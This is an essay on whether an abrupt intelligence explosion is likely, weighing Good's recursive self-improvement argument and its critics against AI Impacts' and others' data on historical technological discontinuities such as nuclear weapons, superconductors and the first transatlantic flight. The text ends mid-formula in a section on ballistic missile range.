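# Discontinuities in the history of technology and the case for an abrupt intelligence explosion

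## What is an intelligence explosion, and what counts as a technological discontinuity?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, accelerating rise in machine ability caused by machines improving their successors. The idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs and began writing about it in the late 1950s. Some people now expect one soon. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated a 60% or higher chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a cluster of people in and around AI safety who expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, become far more capable than any person soon afterwards, and transform the world very shortly after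 that.

Many people doubt that there will be an abrupt intelligence explosion, often for historical reasons. They argue that technology has always needed human developers and has never leapt abruptly ahead, so they see no reason to expect AI to be different. We can check both claims about the past, but first we need to define an intelligence explosion and a technological discontinuity.

### Good's argument

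Good (1959) gave the earliest version of the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He wrote that once people have a good enough machine, they can set it to designing a better one. At that point, he wrote, an "explosion" will clearly occur, and machines will take over all the problems of science and technology.

Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described a route to an intelligence explosion. Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Building one with the latent intelligence of a baby would then be mostly a matter of money, and a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more. People could educate this machine, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.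 In a footnote, Good defined "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". This definition specifies speed, but not whether the progress comes in one leap or in many small steps close together.

Later writers quote the version of the argument in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that leaves human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

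The argument depends on repetition, which Good's paragraph leaves implicit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes it explicit: a first system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than its predecessor at intellectual work, including AI research. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, although a system need not modify itself and can instead build a separate successor. Definitions differ on how much of the work the machines must do. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies the term even where people still do almost all of it, while Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet".

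Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It may be abrupt or drawn out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* set much of the vocabulary, called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it lasts months or years. Thorstad (2024) points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Bostrom thought the takeoff was highly likely to be either fast or moderate.

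Good's paragraph shows that a better designer could design something better still, but not how much better or how long each round would take, so it leaves open how long a takeoff would last. Yudkowsky (2013) took up this gap in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where the central question is how much new ability a system gets by reinvesting the ability it already has. He sketched three answers.

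- In a "fizzle", each further gain in performance costs exponentially more computing power, so the rounds of improvement soon add almost nothing.
- In a "combustion", AI labour gradually raises the growth rate of the world economy. That could still be dramatic, since the economist Robin Hanson, whose views this scenario roughly follows, has predicted an economy that doubles in somewhere between a month and a year.
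- In an "explosion", the AI puts its gains straight back into bigger and faster hardware and better algorithms for its own thinking. Human civilisation has never been able to do the equivalent with human brains. People often call this outcome a "hard takeoff".

### The sceptical argument

Set out in steps, the argument from history goes like this:

1. Technology has always depended on human developers.
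2. Technology has shown no radical discontinuity: it has never leapt abruptly ahead of its past trend.
3. Therefore a sudden, self-improving takeoff of AI is unlikely soon.

Both premises are about the past, so reaching the conclusion requires assuming that AI will develop as earlier technologies did. The conclusion is only that an explosion is unlikely to happen soon, and someone who accepts it can still think one is possible in principle.

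Writers who come closest to this argument rely on different parts of it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, relies mostly on human dependence. He thinks that once people understand a piece of work well enough to specify it as a task, they can hand it to AI, which leaves them with the work between the tasks that is hard to formalise but still essential. A human bottleneck (an input that nobody can speed up or replace, and which therefore limits the whole process) would therefore survive even when AI does 100% of the tasks, and no discontinuity would follow. As a recent precedent, Narayanan cites the many software teams that now use AI to write nearly all their code but ship software only moderately faster.

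Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also starts from dependence on humans, but focuses on human judgment. Each cycle of a self-improvement loop requires an assessment of whether the result is good. An automatic grader can do this where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. But Salvaggio doubts that current models can choose which hypotheses to test, or recognise that an approach has failed, on their own.

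Magnus Vinding's version, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, gives people a smaller role. Vinding says they are only one component in a large system of tools that builds the next generation of tools, and that machines in this system already do calculations no human could. Vinding argues from the historical record that machines have long helped to build better machines, and that the result has been continued growth without an abrupt explosion. The main example comes from a 2010 essay by the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel designs its chips with computers that run on its own earlier chips, so its output feeds directly back into its own capabilities, yet its growth slowed as the company got larger. Vinding grants that the growth rate of the world economy has risen rapidly in the past, but doubts that this will happen again. Naam (2026) restated the sceptical position for the current debate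 in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*.

In a summary in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, AI researcher François Chollet describes human civilisation as a system that has been improving itself for a long time, with individual brains as modules inside it. In AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he grants that recursive self-improvement is real but says it typically does not explode because no system exists in isolation, so when one part speeds up, another becomes the bottleneck.

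Some writers accept the idea of an intelligence explosion but reject the claim that it is sudden. Tyler, in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, thinks it started long ago, in a "man-machine symbiosis" where machines take over from people one domain at a time. Tyler expects people to keep reviewing code even when machines write most of it, but less and less often, so that human involvement ends gradually. According to Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts that change is accelerating and that superintelligence will emerge, but sees no reason to treat this step as more important than earlier ones in the history of the cosmos.

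Thorstad's scepticism relies on neither premise. Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion requires very fast growth, sustained while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude, and that good ideas usually get harder to find as a field advances.

### Three things "sudden" can mean

People on both sides use "sudden" to mean at least three different things, which are easiest to tell apart on a graph of some measure of ability over time.

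A jump in level occurs when progress has followed its usual trend and the next data point lands far above it. Afterwards, progress may continue at the same rate, but from the higher level.

A change in growth rate is a bend in the trend line, which becomes steeper or shallower after a certain date and stays that way. The level need not jump at the bend, so an observer may need several more data points to notice it.

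The remaining case is smooth growth that is very fast, which has neither a gap nor a bend. One rule describes the whole curve. The familiar example is exponential growth, where the quantity rises by the same percentage every year. This can be slower than people expect. Thorstad works out that at 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and that even if it doubled every two years it would take twenty. Hyperbolic growth is much more violent, because the percentage itself rises with the level reached, and the fitted curve goes to infinity at a finite date. In a model of Bostrom's that Thorstad describes, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18. Somebody living through the last few days of that would surely call it sudden, and yet the curve has no break in it. (On a graph whose vertical axis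 marks equal ratios by equal distances, an exponential is a straight line, while a hyperbola still bends upwards.)

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* therefore separates a discontinuous takeoff from a fast but continuous one. It illustrates the distinction with world economic output over the last 10,000 years, which fits a hyperbolic pattern.

Real technologies can show more than one of these shapes at once. AI Impacts, a research project that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, collected several cases in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). One is the superconductor, a material that carries electricity without resistance when it is cold enough. In 1987 a new compound put the highest known superconducting temperature 140 years ahead of the earlier trend. Progress also sped up, from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. Progress in the land speed record sped up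 too, from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, but no car was more than ten years ahead of a single straight line through all the records.

### Measuring a jump in years

Writers in this debate use the word "discontinuity" loosely. Eden and Thorstad use it to mean a turning point in human history, which can't be identified from a chart. AI Impacts defined it more narrowly, so that it can be measured, as progress on some metric far above what its past trend predicted. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years that much progress would have taken at the earlier rate.

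AI Impacts' own example shows how the sum works. A metric stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later a new development takes it to 800. The gain is 200 units, which at the old rate is 100 years of progress. Five years really did pass, so the discontinuity is 95 years:

(800 − 600) ÷ 2 − 5 = 95

Subtracting the elapsed time matters more than this example suggests. Suppose the metric had stayed at 600 for a century and then jumped to 800. The jump would only match the progress the old trend predicted for that century, so the discontinuity would be 100 − 100 = 0 years. The old rate matters too, because a large gain on a fast trend can represent fewer years of progress than a small gain on a slow one. If the metric had been rising by 40 units a year, the trend would have predicted 800 after five years, and again there would be no discontinuity.

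The same method works for exponential trends, with doublings in place of units. If a metric normally doubles every ten years and then rises eightfold in five, it has doubled three times. That is 30 years of progress at the usual rate, so the discontinuity is 25 years.

All this depends on how one defines the past trend, which is often a judgment call. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, researchers treated each trend as linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and leaned towards exponential in ambiguous cases. They calculated the past rate of progress as the average between the first and last points of the period they judged relevant. If a metric was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then climbed steeply, they might compare a 1992 record only with the progress since 1967. They accepted a new, faster trend only after two surprising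 points in a row. A lasting change in growth rate can therefore register as one or two discontinuities before researchers treat it as the new trend.

AI Impacts recorded any discontinuity worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. A discontinuity is large if it is worth at least 100 years. The worked example, at 95 years, is just below that threshold, but would have met it if the metric had reached 810 units instead of 800.

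A robust discontinuity lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of the past trend. Size alone is not enough, because some past trends are so sparse or erratic that almost any new point would miss the trend line. A researcher judged each case individually, without a formula, to decide whether there had been an established trend to depart from.

The choice of curve can determine whether an advance counts as a discontinuity. AI Impacts looked at the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest line-of-battle ships between 1637 and 1876. It found eleven discontinuities of between ten and a hundred years when it used the usual linear or exponential trends, but none above ten years when it used a hyperbolic curve. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous civilian steamship, was about 400 years ahead of the naval trend if one expects exponential progress, and 11 or 13 years ahead if one expects hyperbolic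 progress.

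## How often has a technology jumped far ahead of its past trend?

The fullest count of technological jumps comes from AI Impacts, whose researchers worked on it from 2015 to 2020. They found many, including ten that were both very large and hard to explain away. It is harder to tell how common such jumps are in general, because the researchers deliberately searched for them.

### How AI Impacts chose and measured its cases

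AI Impacts began by looking for possible examples. Its researchers asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty on their website, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt jumps. They collected around ninety suggestions. Some were technologies, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin (a machine that removes the seeds from cotton), and others were trends, such as the height of buildings. At the end of 2019, they had still not started or not finished investigating about fifty of them.

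The researchers needed a metric for each suggestion, and usually had many to choose from. A better cotton gin might change the amount of cotton one worker can clean in a day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton, or the number of injured workers. They picked metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which they could find data. They left out metrics that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

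They made a fresh guess about the past trend at each data point. They didn't test points with fewer than two predecessors, or points where they suspected older records were missing.

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) required a bigger jump to judge a discontinuity robust when the past trend was more ambiguous. For example, the data on book production in Western Europe has one point every fifty or hundred years. When the data is that sparse and the trend is noisy, it isn't very surprising if a point is sometimes a century ahead of the trend.

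### The ten clearest jumps

AI Impacts investigated 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends had at least one discontinuity equal to more than ten years of progress at the past rate, and fifteen had at least one equal to more than a hundred years. The 88 discontinuities came from 63 events, because one event can break several records. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, for instance, set one record for carrying passengers and another for carrying weapons.

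Of the 63 events, ten produced large, robust discontinuities. Another five produced robust discontinuities of ten to a hundred years. The remaining 48 departed from trends too unclear for anyone to be confident that something unusual had happened.

| Event | Year | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
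| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun (German artillery) | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
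| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy released per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Nuclear weapons alone show that technology can leap abruptly ahead of its past trend. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful. The nuclear weapons of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

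Many of the details are unreliable. The researchers kept finding and correcting errors, and Grace expected that there were more. But Grace would have been surprised if better data had added more than three events to the list of ten, or removed more than three.

### Why the rates differ so much

AI Impacts reported how often large robust discontinuities occurred in several ways. On average there were:

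- 0.001 per trend per year, or one every thousand years
- 1.4 for every hundred new data points
- enough of them to account for 14% of a trend's total progress.

All three figures could be true of a single trend, though they look inconsistent. For example, a trend might run for 1,000 years and have about 70 data points, with one large robust discontinuity. That is 0.001 discontinuities per year, or one in 70 data points (1.4%). Since a large discontinuity is usually a big gain, this one could easily cover, in a single year, 14% of the distance from the trend's lowest value to its highest.

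The rate per year is the useful figure for estimating whether a jump will happen next year. The 14% is more relevant to someone who already expects a technology to improve enormously and wants to know how much of that improvement will arrive in a single jump.

The rate per year also depends on the averaging method. AI Impacts calculated a rate for each trend and then averaged the rates, so a trend lasting one century counted as much as one that began in prehistory. When it pooled the years of all the metrics instead, it got about 0.02% a year. That figure depends mostly on how many thousands of early years, with hardly any data, are included.

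None of these rates is an estimate for technology in general, because AI Impacts asked for examples of jumps and then chose metrics in which jumps seemed likely. It therefore described its figures as a loose upper bound for similar trends. Even in this sample, only 32% of the trends had a large robust discontinuity.

However, the researchers may have missed some jumps, because they examined only a limited period of some trends. Grace also finished the project thinking that discontinuities were more common than she had previously thought, partly because the team had found many where it wasn't particularly looking for them.

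### A less selective sample

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by starting from a list that other people had made for a different purpose. *Added techprior database* (Sempere, 2020) covers 50 technologies from Wikipedia's histories of technology, including ceramics, radar, condoms and roller coasters. Sempere read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its history contained a discontinuity and how big it was.

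He thought 19 of the 50 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of them (24% of the list) "big": aviation, nuclear technology, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, the automobile, the transistor, and the polymerase chain reaction (a method of copying DNA).

This is a better sample than AI Impacts had, but it includes hardly any measurements. Sempere counted aluminium because new refining processes made it cheap, cars because Ford produced them faster, and petroleum because the industry took off around 1850. Growth in an industry is not the same as a jump in what a technology can do. Sempere's own notes list the transistor only as a "maybe". He dated its jump to the MOSFET, the type of transistor that made integrated circuits possible, but later conceded that early MOSFETs were worse than the existing type.

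Sempere discounted his own results for reasons like these. He suspected that his interest in discontinuities led him to see too many of them. He guessed that a thorough investigation would confirm only a third of the 12 big cases as large and robust. That leaves 4 in 50, which he rounded to a 10% chance that a technology ever has such a jump. Earlier work by AI Impacts provides a small check on that guess. Its researchers had looked at eight of the same technologies, nearly all of which Sempere had marked as plausibly having a big discontinuity, and had found discontinuities in three, all large and robust.

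He also thought the demand for robustness was too strict because it excludes real jumps that are poorly recorded. His example was the fall in book prices after Gutenberg's printing press, which AI Impacts did not count.

To get a yearly rate, Sempere looked at how long the big jumps took to arrive, leaving out printing because its history is very long. He counted from 1750 or from the beginning of the technology, whichever came later, and got an average of 88 years, which suggests a chance of about 1% a year for technologies that jump at all. Multiplying this by the 10% chance that a technology is one of these gives 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts' rate of 0.001. I would not put much weight on the match, because it depends on the guess that one case in three would hold up.

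### The *Great Eastern* and the choice of curve

Both counts depend on what one takes the old trend to be. The SS *Great Eastern*, an iron steamship designed by the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, was about six times larger by volume than any other ship when it launched in 1858. It looks much less exceptional against a hyperbolic trend in ship size than against an exponential one.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) estimates that the *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of an exponential trend in tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, and 407 years ahead in weight. AI Impacts had no long record of the world's largest ships, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's biggest warships. This was reasonable, because three years before the *Great Eastern*, the largest ship of any kind was only slightly bigger than the largest warship.

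But the Navy's ships had not been growing exponentially. Their tonnage fitted a hyperbola better:

tonnage = 1 ÷ ∛(c × year + d)

Here c and d are constants chosen to fit the data. On this curve, 1 ÷ tonnage³ falls in a straight line and reaches zero in about 1869, when the tonnage becomes infinite. Tonnage doubles each time the number of years left before that date shrinks to an eighth. The doubling that begins 80 years before the date therefore takes 70 years, and the next one takes less than nine.

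The *Great Eastern* was 11 years ahead of this hyperbola, the largest lead possible for a ship from 1858. The hyperbola predicts ships of every size by 1869, so no ship from 1858 could be more than 11 years early, however large it was. The short lead therefore doesn't show that the *Great Eastern* was an ordinary ship. The same limit partly explains why the Navy's own discontinuities disappear when measured against the hyperbola.

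The hyperbola was also a bad guide to what came next. It implied infinitely large ships in 1869, but on many measures it took about forty years for anyone to build a bigger ship than the *Great Eastern*. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Sempere used this delay to measure the jump. He noted that no ship exceeded the *Great Eastern*'s length of 211 metres until 1899, and called this a discontinuity of about 40 years. This method avoids fitting a curve but can only be applied in hindsight.

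So the same ship was 416, 41 or 11 years early. I think the exponential figure is too high, because warships were already growing faster than that trend by the 1850s. But all three exceed ten years, and nobody surpassed the ship for four decades, so it was clearly ahead of its time.

Sempere found the same problem in records for travelling around the world. One can extend the past trend by assuming that the record time falls each year by a fixed number of hours or by a fixed percentage. An aeroplane's record in 1931 was 11 years early on the first assumption and 40.5 years early on the second. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was 1 year early on the first and 27.5 years early on the second. The percentage trend is more sensible, since the fixed-hours trend would soon have predicted negative journey times.

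### Jumps often come with a new rate of progress

Grace judged at a glance that 15 of AI Impacts' 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress at some point. In 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. These 14 make up 70% of the 20 trends that had discontinuities.

The oldest example is the Pyramid of Djoser. The height of the tallest structures had taken seven thousand years to rise from 5 to 13 metres, and Djoser's pyramid was 62.5 metres tall. Over about the next hundred years, four more pyramids raised the record to 146.5 metres. The record temperature for superconductors made a similar jump in the 1980s. The aircraft speed record had been rising by 16 miles per hour each year until 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, reached a speed 19 years ahead of the trend. The record then rose by 129 miles per hour each year.

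Some trends changed pace without a clear jump. Book production in Western Europe had been doubling every 104 years, and soon after the printing press it was doubling every 43. The brightest artificial light had been getting about half a percent brighter each year. From around 1943, when argon flashes appeared, its brightness grew by an average of 90% a year for 65 years, mostly because of lasers. AI Impacts measured the argon flash as a jump of about 1,000 years of progress at the past rate, but Grace judged that the jump was not robust.

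If the link is real, a jump would be a warning of more fast progress to come. But Grace described the link as a quick observation that somebody should check. AI Impacts' method also produces some of the link automatically, because the researchers could count the first points on a faster trend as discontinuities. And fast progress doesn't always follow a jump, since nobody built a taller structure than the pyramids for nearly four thousand years.

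### Larger datasets

I know of no study that has repeated AI Impacts' investigation on a random sample of trends. Later researchers have analysed far more data but measured something slightly different.

*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) covers 6.8 million attempts to solve about 6,700 problems in nine fields, including superconductors, protein structures, programming contests and Formula 1 racing. In all nine, records came in bursts separated by long gaps. The longer a field had gone without a record, the longer the next one was likely to take.

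The number of records grew faster than the logarithm of the number of attempts, but more slowly than in proportion to the attempts. Logarithmic growth would be expected if every attempt were an independent random draw, and proportional growth if every attempt had the same chance of beating the record. Yin and Wang reproduced the pattern with a model in which people sometimes start from scratch and sometimes improve one component of the best existing solution. In the model, each successful improvement moves the search to a fresh component, where further gains are easier to find, so one record tends to bring others.

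This fits Grace's impression that a jump can signal faster progress to come. But a record in this dataset can be a tiny improvement, time is measured in attempts rather than years, and about 5.8 million of the attempts come from a single website for data science competitions. The dataset is therefore better evidence about when improvements come than about how often large jumps happen.

Commercial products show a similar pattern. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) used 1.74 million records from the catalogues of two electronic component distributors to track 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips. It looked for spurts in which the best products improved by more than about 26% in a year, and 77.8% of these spurts lasted a single year. On average, 79.3% of the improvement over the three years from the start of a spurt came in the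 first year.

The last figure is less impressive than it looks. Each three-year window had to begin with a gain of more than 26%, while the other two years could contain no progress at all, so this requirement favored the first year. A 26% improvement also need not be a discontinuity, because on a fast trend it might be less than a year's normal progress. However, M'Hamdi and Jeong cite an older study of 14 technologies by Sood and Tellis, which also found steps separated by long flat stretches.

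Research on the long-run cost of technologies finds much smoother progress. Farmer and Lafond, in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), modelled the cost of each technology as a random walk. Each year, the logarithm of the cost changes from its previous value by a fixed amount, called the drift, plus a random shock. This produces a noisy exponential trend. Magee and others studied more than 30 areas of technology and also found roughly exponential trends, at very different rates.

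The model also helps to explain why some jumps are so enormous when one measures them in years. A shock puts a technology ahead of its trend by

years ahead = shock ÷ drift

If a technology's cost normally falls by about 10% a year, with typical shocks of about 10%, it would need a shock ten times the usual size to get ten years ahead of its trend, which is practically impossible under the model. But if the cost normally falls by only 1% a year, an ordinary 10% shock is enough. Progress in building height was far slower. The tallest structures before Djoser's pyramid had grown by 8 metres in seven thousand years, and at that pace one extra metre equals almost nine centuries of progress.

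None of this rules out large jumps on fast trends. Farmer and Lafond assumed that shocks follow a bell curve, which implies that extreme shocks almost never happen, but they sometimes do, as with nuclear weapons.

### Single features jump more than overall performance

The kind of metric made a big difference in AI Impacts' data. Its researchers separated features, which are desirable but not the main point of a technology, from measures of how well the technology does its job. A ship's size is a feature, whereas the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day is close to the whole purpose of a cotton gin.

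| Kind of metric | Trends | Trends with a discontinuity | Discontinuities per trend | Large discontinuities per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product | 16 | 13 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical feature, such as light intensity | 8 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Overall performance of a product | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Everything else | 8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The two telegraph cables show how narrow a jump can be. The 1858 cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message. That was far faster than a ship for a short note, but by Grace's calculation a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts measured the speed of a 140-character message and found a jump of two thousand years. Four of the ten clearest events came from just three metrics of this sort, all measuring speed across the Atlantic.

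The performance row covers only six trends, so I wouldn't rely on its exact numbers. Features are also easier to measure, and jumps in them may be easier for people to notice and suggest. AI Impacts had three metrics for a technology's overall value, taking cost into account, and found no discontinuities in any. But these metrics were so hard to measure that it could have missed some.

### What is left of the sceptic's claim

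A more careful sceptical argument, made in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), is that large jumps are rare where many people are already working hard to improve something. Researchers in such a field divide the work into many smaller problems, so a breakthrough on one of them adds only a little to overall progress. They also solve the easy problems first, which makes a single transformative insight harder to find. The paper allows that a big enough change of approach could replace the old problems with new ones and bring a different rate of progress.

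The difference between features and overall performance fits this argument, since people usually care more about performance, which depends on more parts. But if progress is smoother when it depends on many parts, metrics in basic physics should be especially jumpy, and Grace found that they were not. Grace also listed the effect of effort on jumps as an open question, so nobody has tested the central point of the argument on this data.

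Large, clear jumps are uncommon in any given year, and they are more common in a technology's individual features than in its overall performance. AI Impacts found none in about two thirds of the trends it studied, even though it chose those trends because they looked likely to have jumps.

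## What caused the largest jumps?

AI Impacts' ten clearest jumps had several causes, some more likely than others to occur in AI research. New physics led to nuclear weapons and to superconductors that work at much higher temperatures. Aircraft and missiles improved for years before they had the range to cross an ocean. The telegraph sent messages by wire instead of by ship. A few other records were broken because someone paid for something nobody else had thought worth the money, as with the Pyramid of Djoser and, apparently, Brunel's *Great Eastern*.

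### New physical effects

Fat Man, the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, was about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend in explosive power per weight. The lead is still more than 3,000 years if one assumes a straight-line trend or leaves out gunpowder, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*.

Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, traced the jump to a natural gap between the energy densities of chemical and nuclear sources. Chemical explosives draw on the electromagnetic force, while nuclear weapons draw on the much stronger force that holds an atomic nucleus together. A kilogram of TNT stores 4.6 megajoules, and a kilogram of hydrogen, the richest chemical fuel on Grace's list, stores 142. The weakest nuclear source on the list, tritium, stores about 580,000, and uranium stores about 80 million. A nuclear weapon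 could therefore release a tiny fraction of its potential energy and still be far more powerful than any chemical explosive of the same weight. Fat Man released about one four-thousandth of the energy that its own weight of uranium could in principle release.

A large gap in potential does not guarantee a jump, because the first version of a technology may use very little of that potential. Grace gives the example of jet-propelled cars, which can go much faster than piston-engined ones, although the first to break the land speed record broke it only narrowly. Grace argued that even the first nuclear weapons had to be powerful. A nuclear explosion needs a critical mass, which is enough material for the splitting of each atom to set off at least one more. Grace thought that even if people had known about nuclear reactions for centuries and had spent a little on them every year, they would have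 gone straight from no nuclear weapons to powerful ones.

A commenter on Grace's post objected that weak nuclear bombs are possible. A crude one can blow itself apart before much of its material has reacted, and the United States later built the Davy Crockett, with a yield of only 10 tons of TNT. But a weak bomb still needs uranium or plutonium, and about 90% of the cost of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first bombs, went on factories and producing that material. A weak bomb would probably have saved little money, so there was not much reason to build one first.

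The jump in power per weight did not bring a jump in value for money. AI Impacts estimated, in 2014 dollars, that a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. The same explosive power from an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 counting only the cost of making one more bomb, or about $111,000 with the cost of the whole Manhattan Project spread over the nine bombs built by the end of the first test series in 1946. The comparison favours TNT, because its price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but the figures give no evidence that nuclear weapons were cheap at first. They seem to have become cheap later, since a very rough estimate for weapons the United States was planning in 2013 is $400 per ton of TNT equivalent.

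Superconductors are a different case, because their jump went against what physicists believed was possible. Physicists discovered superconductivity in 1911, in mercury cooled to 4.2 kelvin (about −269 °C). Over the next 75 years they slowly raised the record to just under 30 K, which the leading theory appeared to set as the limit, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* (2020). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at 35 K. This was surprising mainly because of the theory, and was only 26 years ahead of the trend. A year later a related ceramic, YBa2Cu3O7, reached 93 K. The record had been rising by 0.41 K a year, so the size of the second jump was

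(93 − 35) ÷ 0.41 − 1 ≈ 140 years

The new family of materials gave researchers a few years of quick gains, which then mostly ran out. The record reached about 125 K by 1988 and passed 130 K in 1993. At normal pressure it then stayed at 133 K for 33 years, according to Parallax's *the ceiling*.

The closest equivalent in AI would be a way of learning or reasoning that is far more efficient than present methods. Some people think general intelligence is different in kind from what current neural networks do, with little of value on the way to it. For that to cause a jump, early versions would have to be either impossible or not useful enough to build. The analogy is weak here, because researchers can usually try a new algorithm on a small scale, and there is no agreed equivalent of a critical mass. But a weak early version may not give much warning, since only a year passed between the first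 ceramic and the 93 K record. There is also no table of energies for algorithms, so nobody can look up how far today's methods are from the best possible ones.

### Thresholds

Aircraft were faster than ships for years before any of them could fly across the Atlantic. The first one to make the crossing raised the speed record for it by the equivalent of 351 years of progress at the earlier rate, although the speed of aircraft had not jumped.

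The old trend came from ships. Steamships took more than 10 days to cross the Atlantic in the late 1830s and about 6 days by the 1870s, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*. By 1909 the fastest liner averaged about 30 miles per hour. AI Impacts' estimate of the jump's size implies that the ship speed record had been rising by about a quarter of a mile per hour each year.

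Planes improved much faster. The Wright Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* found no jump of more than ten years in the airspeed record from then until 1956. Planes built for long distances were slower than the record-breakers. The one that crossed the Atlantic in 1919 averaged 122 miles per hour, a gain of just under 6 miles per hour a year since the Wright Flyer.

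Early planes lacked the range for the crossing. The first ones flew only hundreds of feet, and the crossing required about 1,600 miles nonstop. The table is based on straight lines through the speeds above and shows how the record changed while planes were gaining the range they needed.

| Year | Fastest ship (mph) | Long-distance plane (mph) | Can the plane cross? | Atlantic record (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
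| 1903 | 28.5 | 30 | No | 28.5 |
| 1909 | 30 | 64.5 | No | 30 |
| 1914 | 31 | 93 | No | 31 |
| 1918 | 32 | 116 | No | 32 |
| 1919 | 32.5 | 122 | Yes | 122 |

In 1919 the British aviators John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across the Atlantic in a modified bomber in about 16 hours. Their flight raised the speed record in the table by 89.5 miles per hour. If ships had kept improving by a quarter of a mile per hour each year, they would have needed 358 years to gain that much, which is close to AI Impacts' figure.

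The jump was so large because planes took so long to gain the range for the crossing. A plane that could have crossed in 1903 would have been only six years ahead of the ships. Each year after that, planes gained about 5.5 miles per hour more than ships did, which added 22 years to the potential jump. After 16 years it had grown to 6 + (16 × 22) = 358 years. If planes had gained the range by 1909, the jump would have been 138 years.

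By 1914 planes were already about three times as fast as the best liners, so anyone who expected the range of planes to keep growing could have predicted a large jump in the Atlantic speed record. The *Daily Mail* had even offered a large cash prize for the first crossing, though it suspended the offer during the First World War. The date was harder to predict than the size of the jump, since it depended on how quickly range improved.

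Intercontinental missiles crossed a similar threshold in August 1957, when the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7. The time needed to send a weapon from Moscow to New York fell from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that the R-7 travelled at about 10,000 knots (nautical miles per hour), a speed about 500 years ahead of the trend.

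A missile's range depends directly on its speed. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it travels like a thrown stone. If one ignores air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the furthest it can go is

range = (launch speed)² ÷ g

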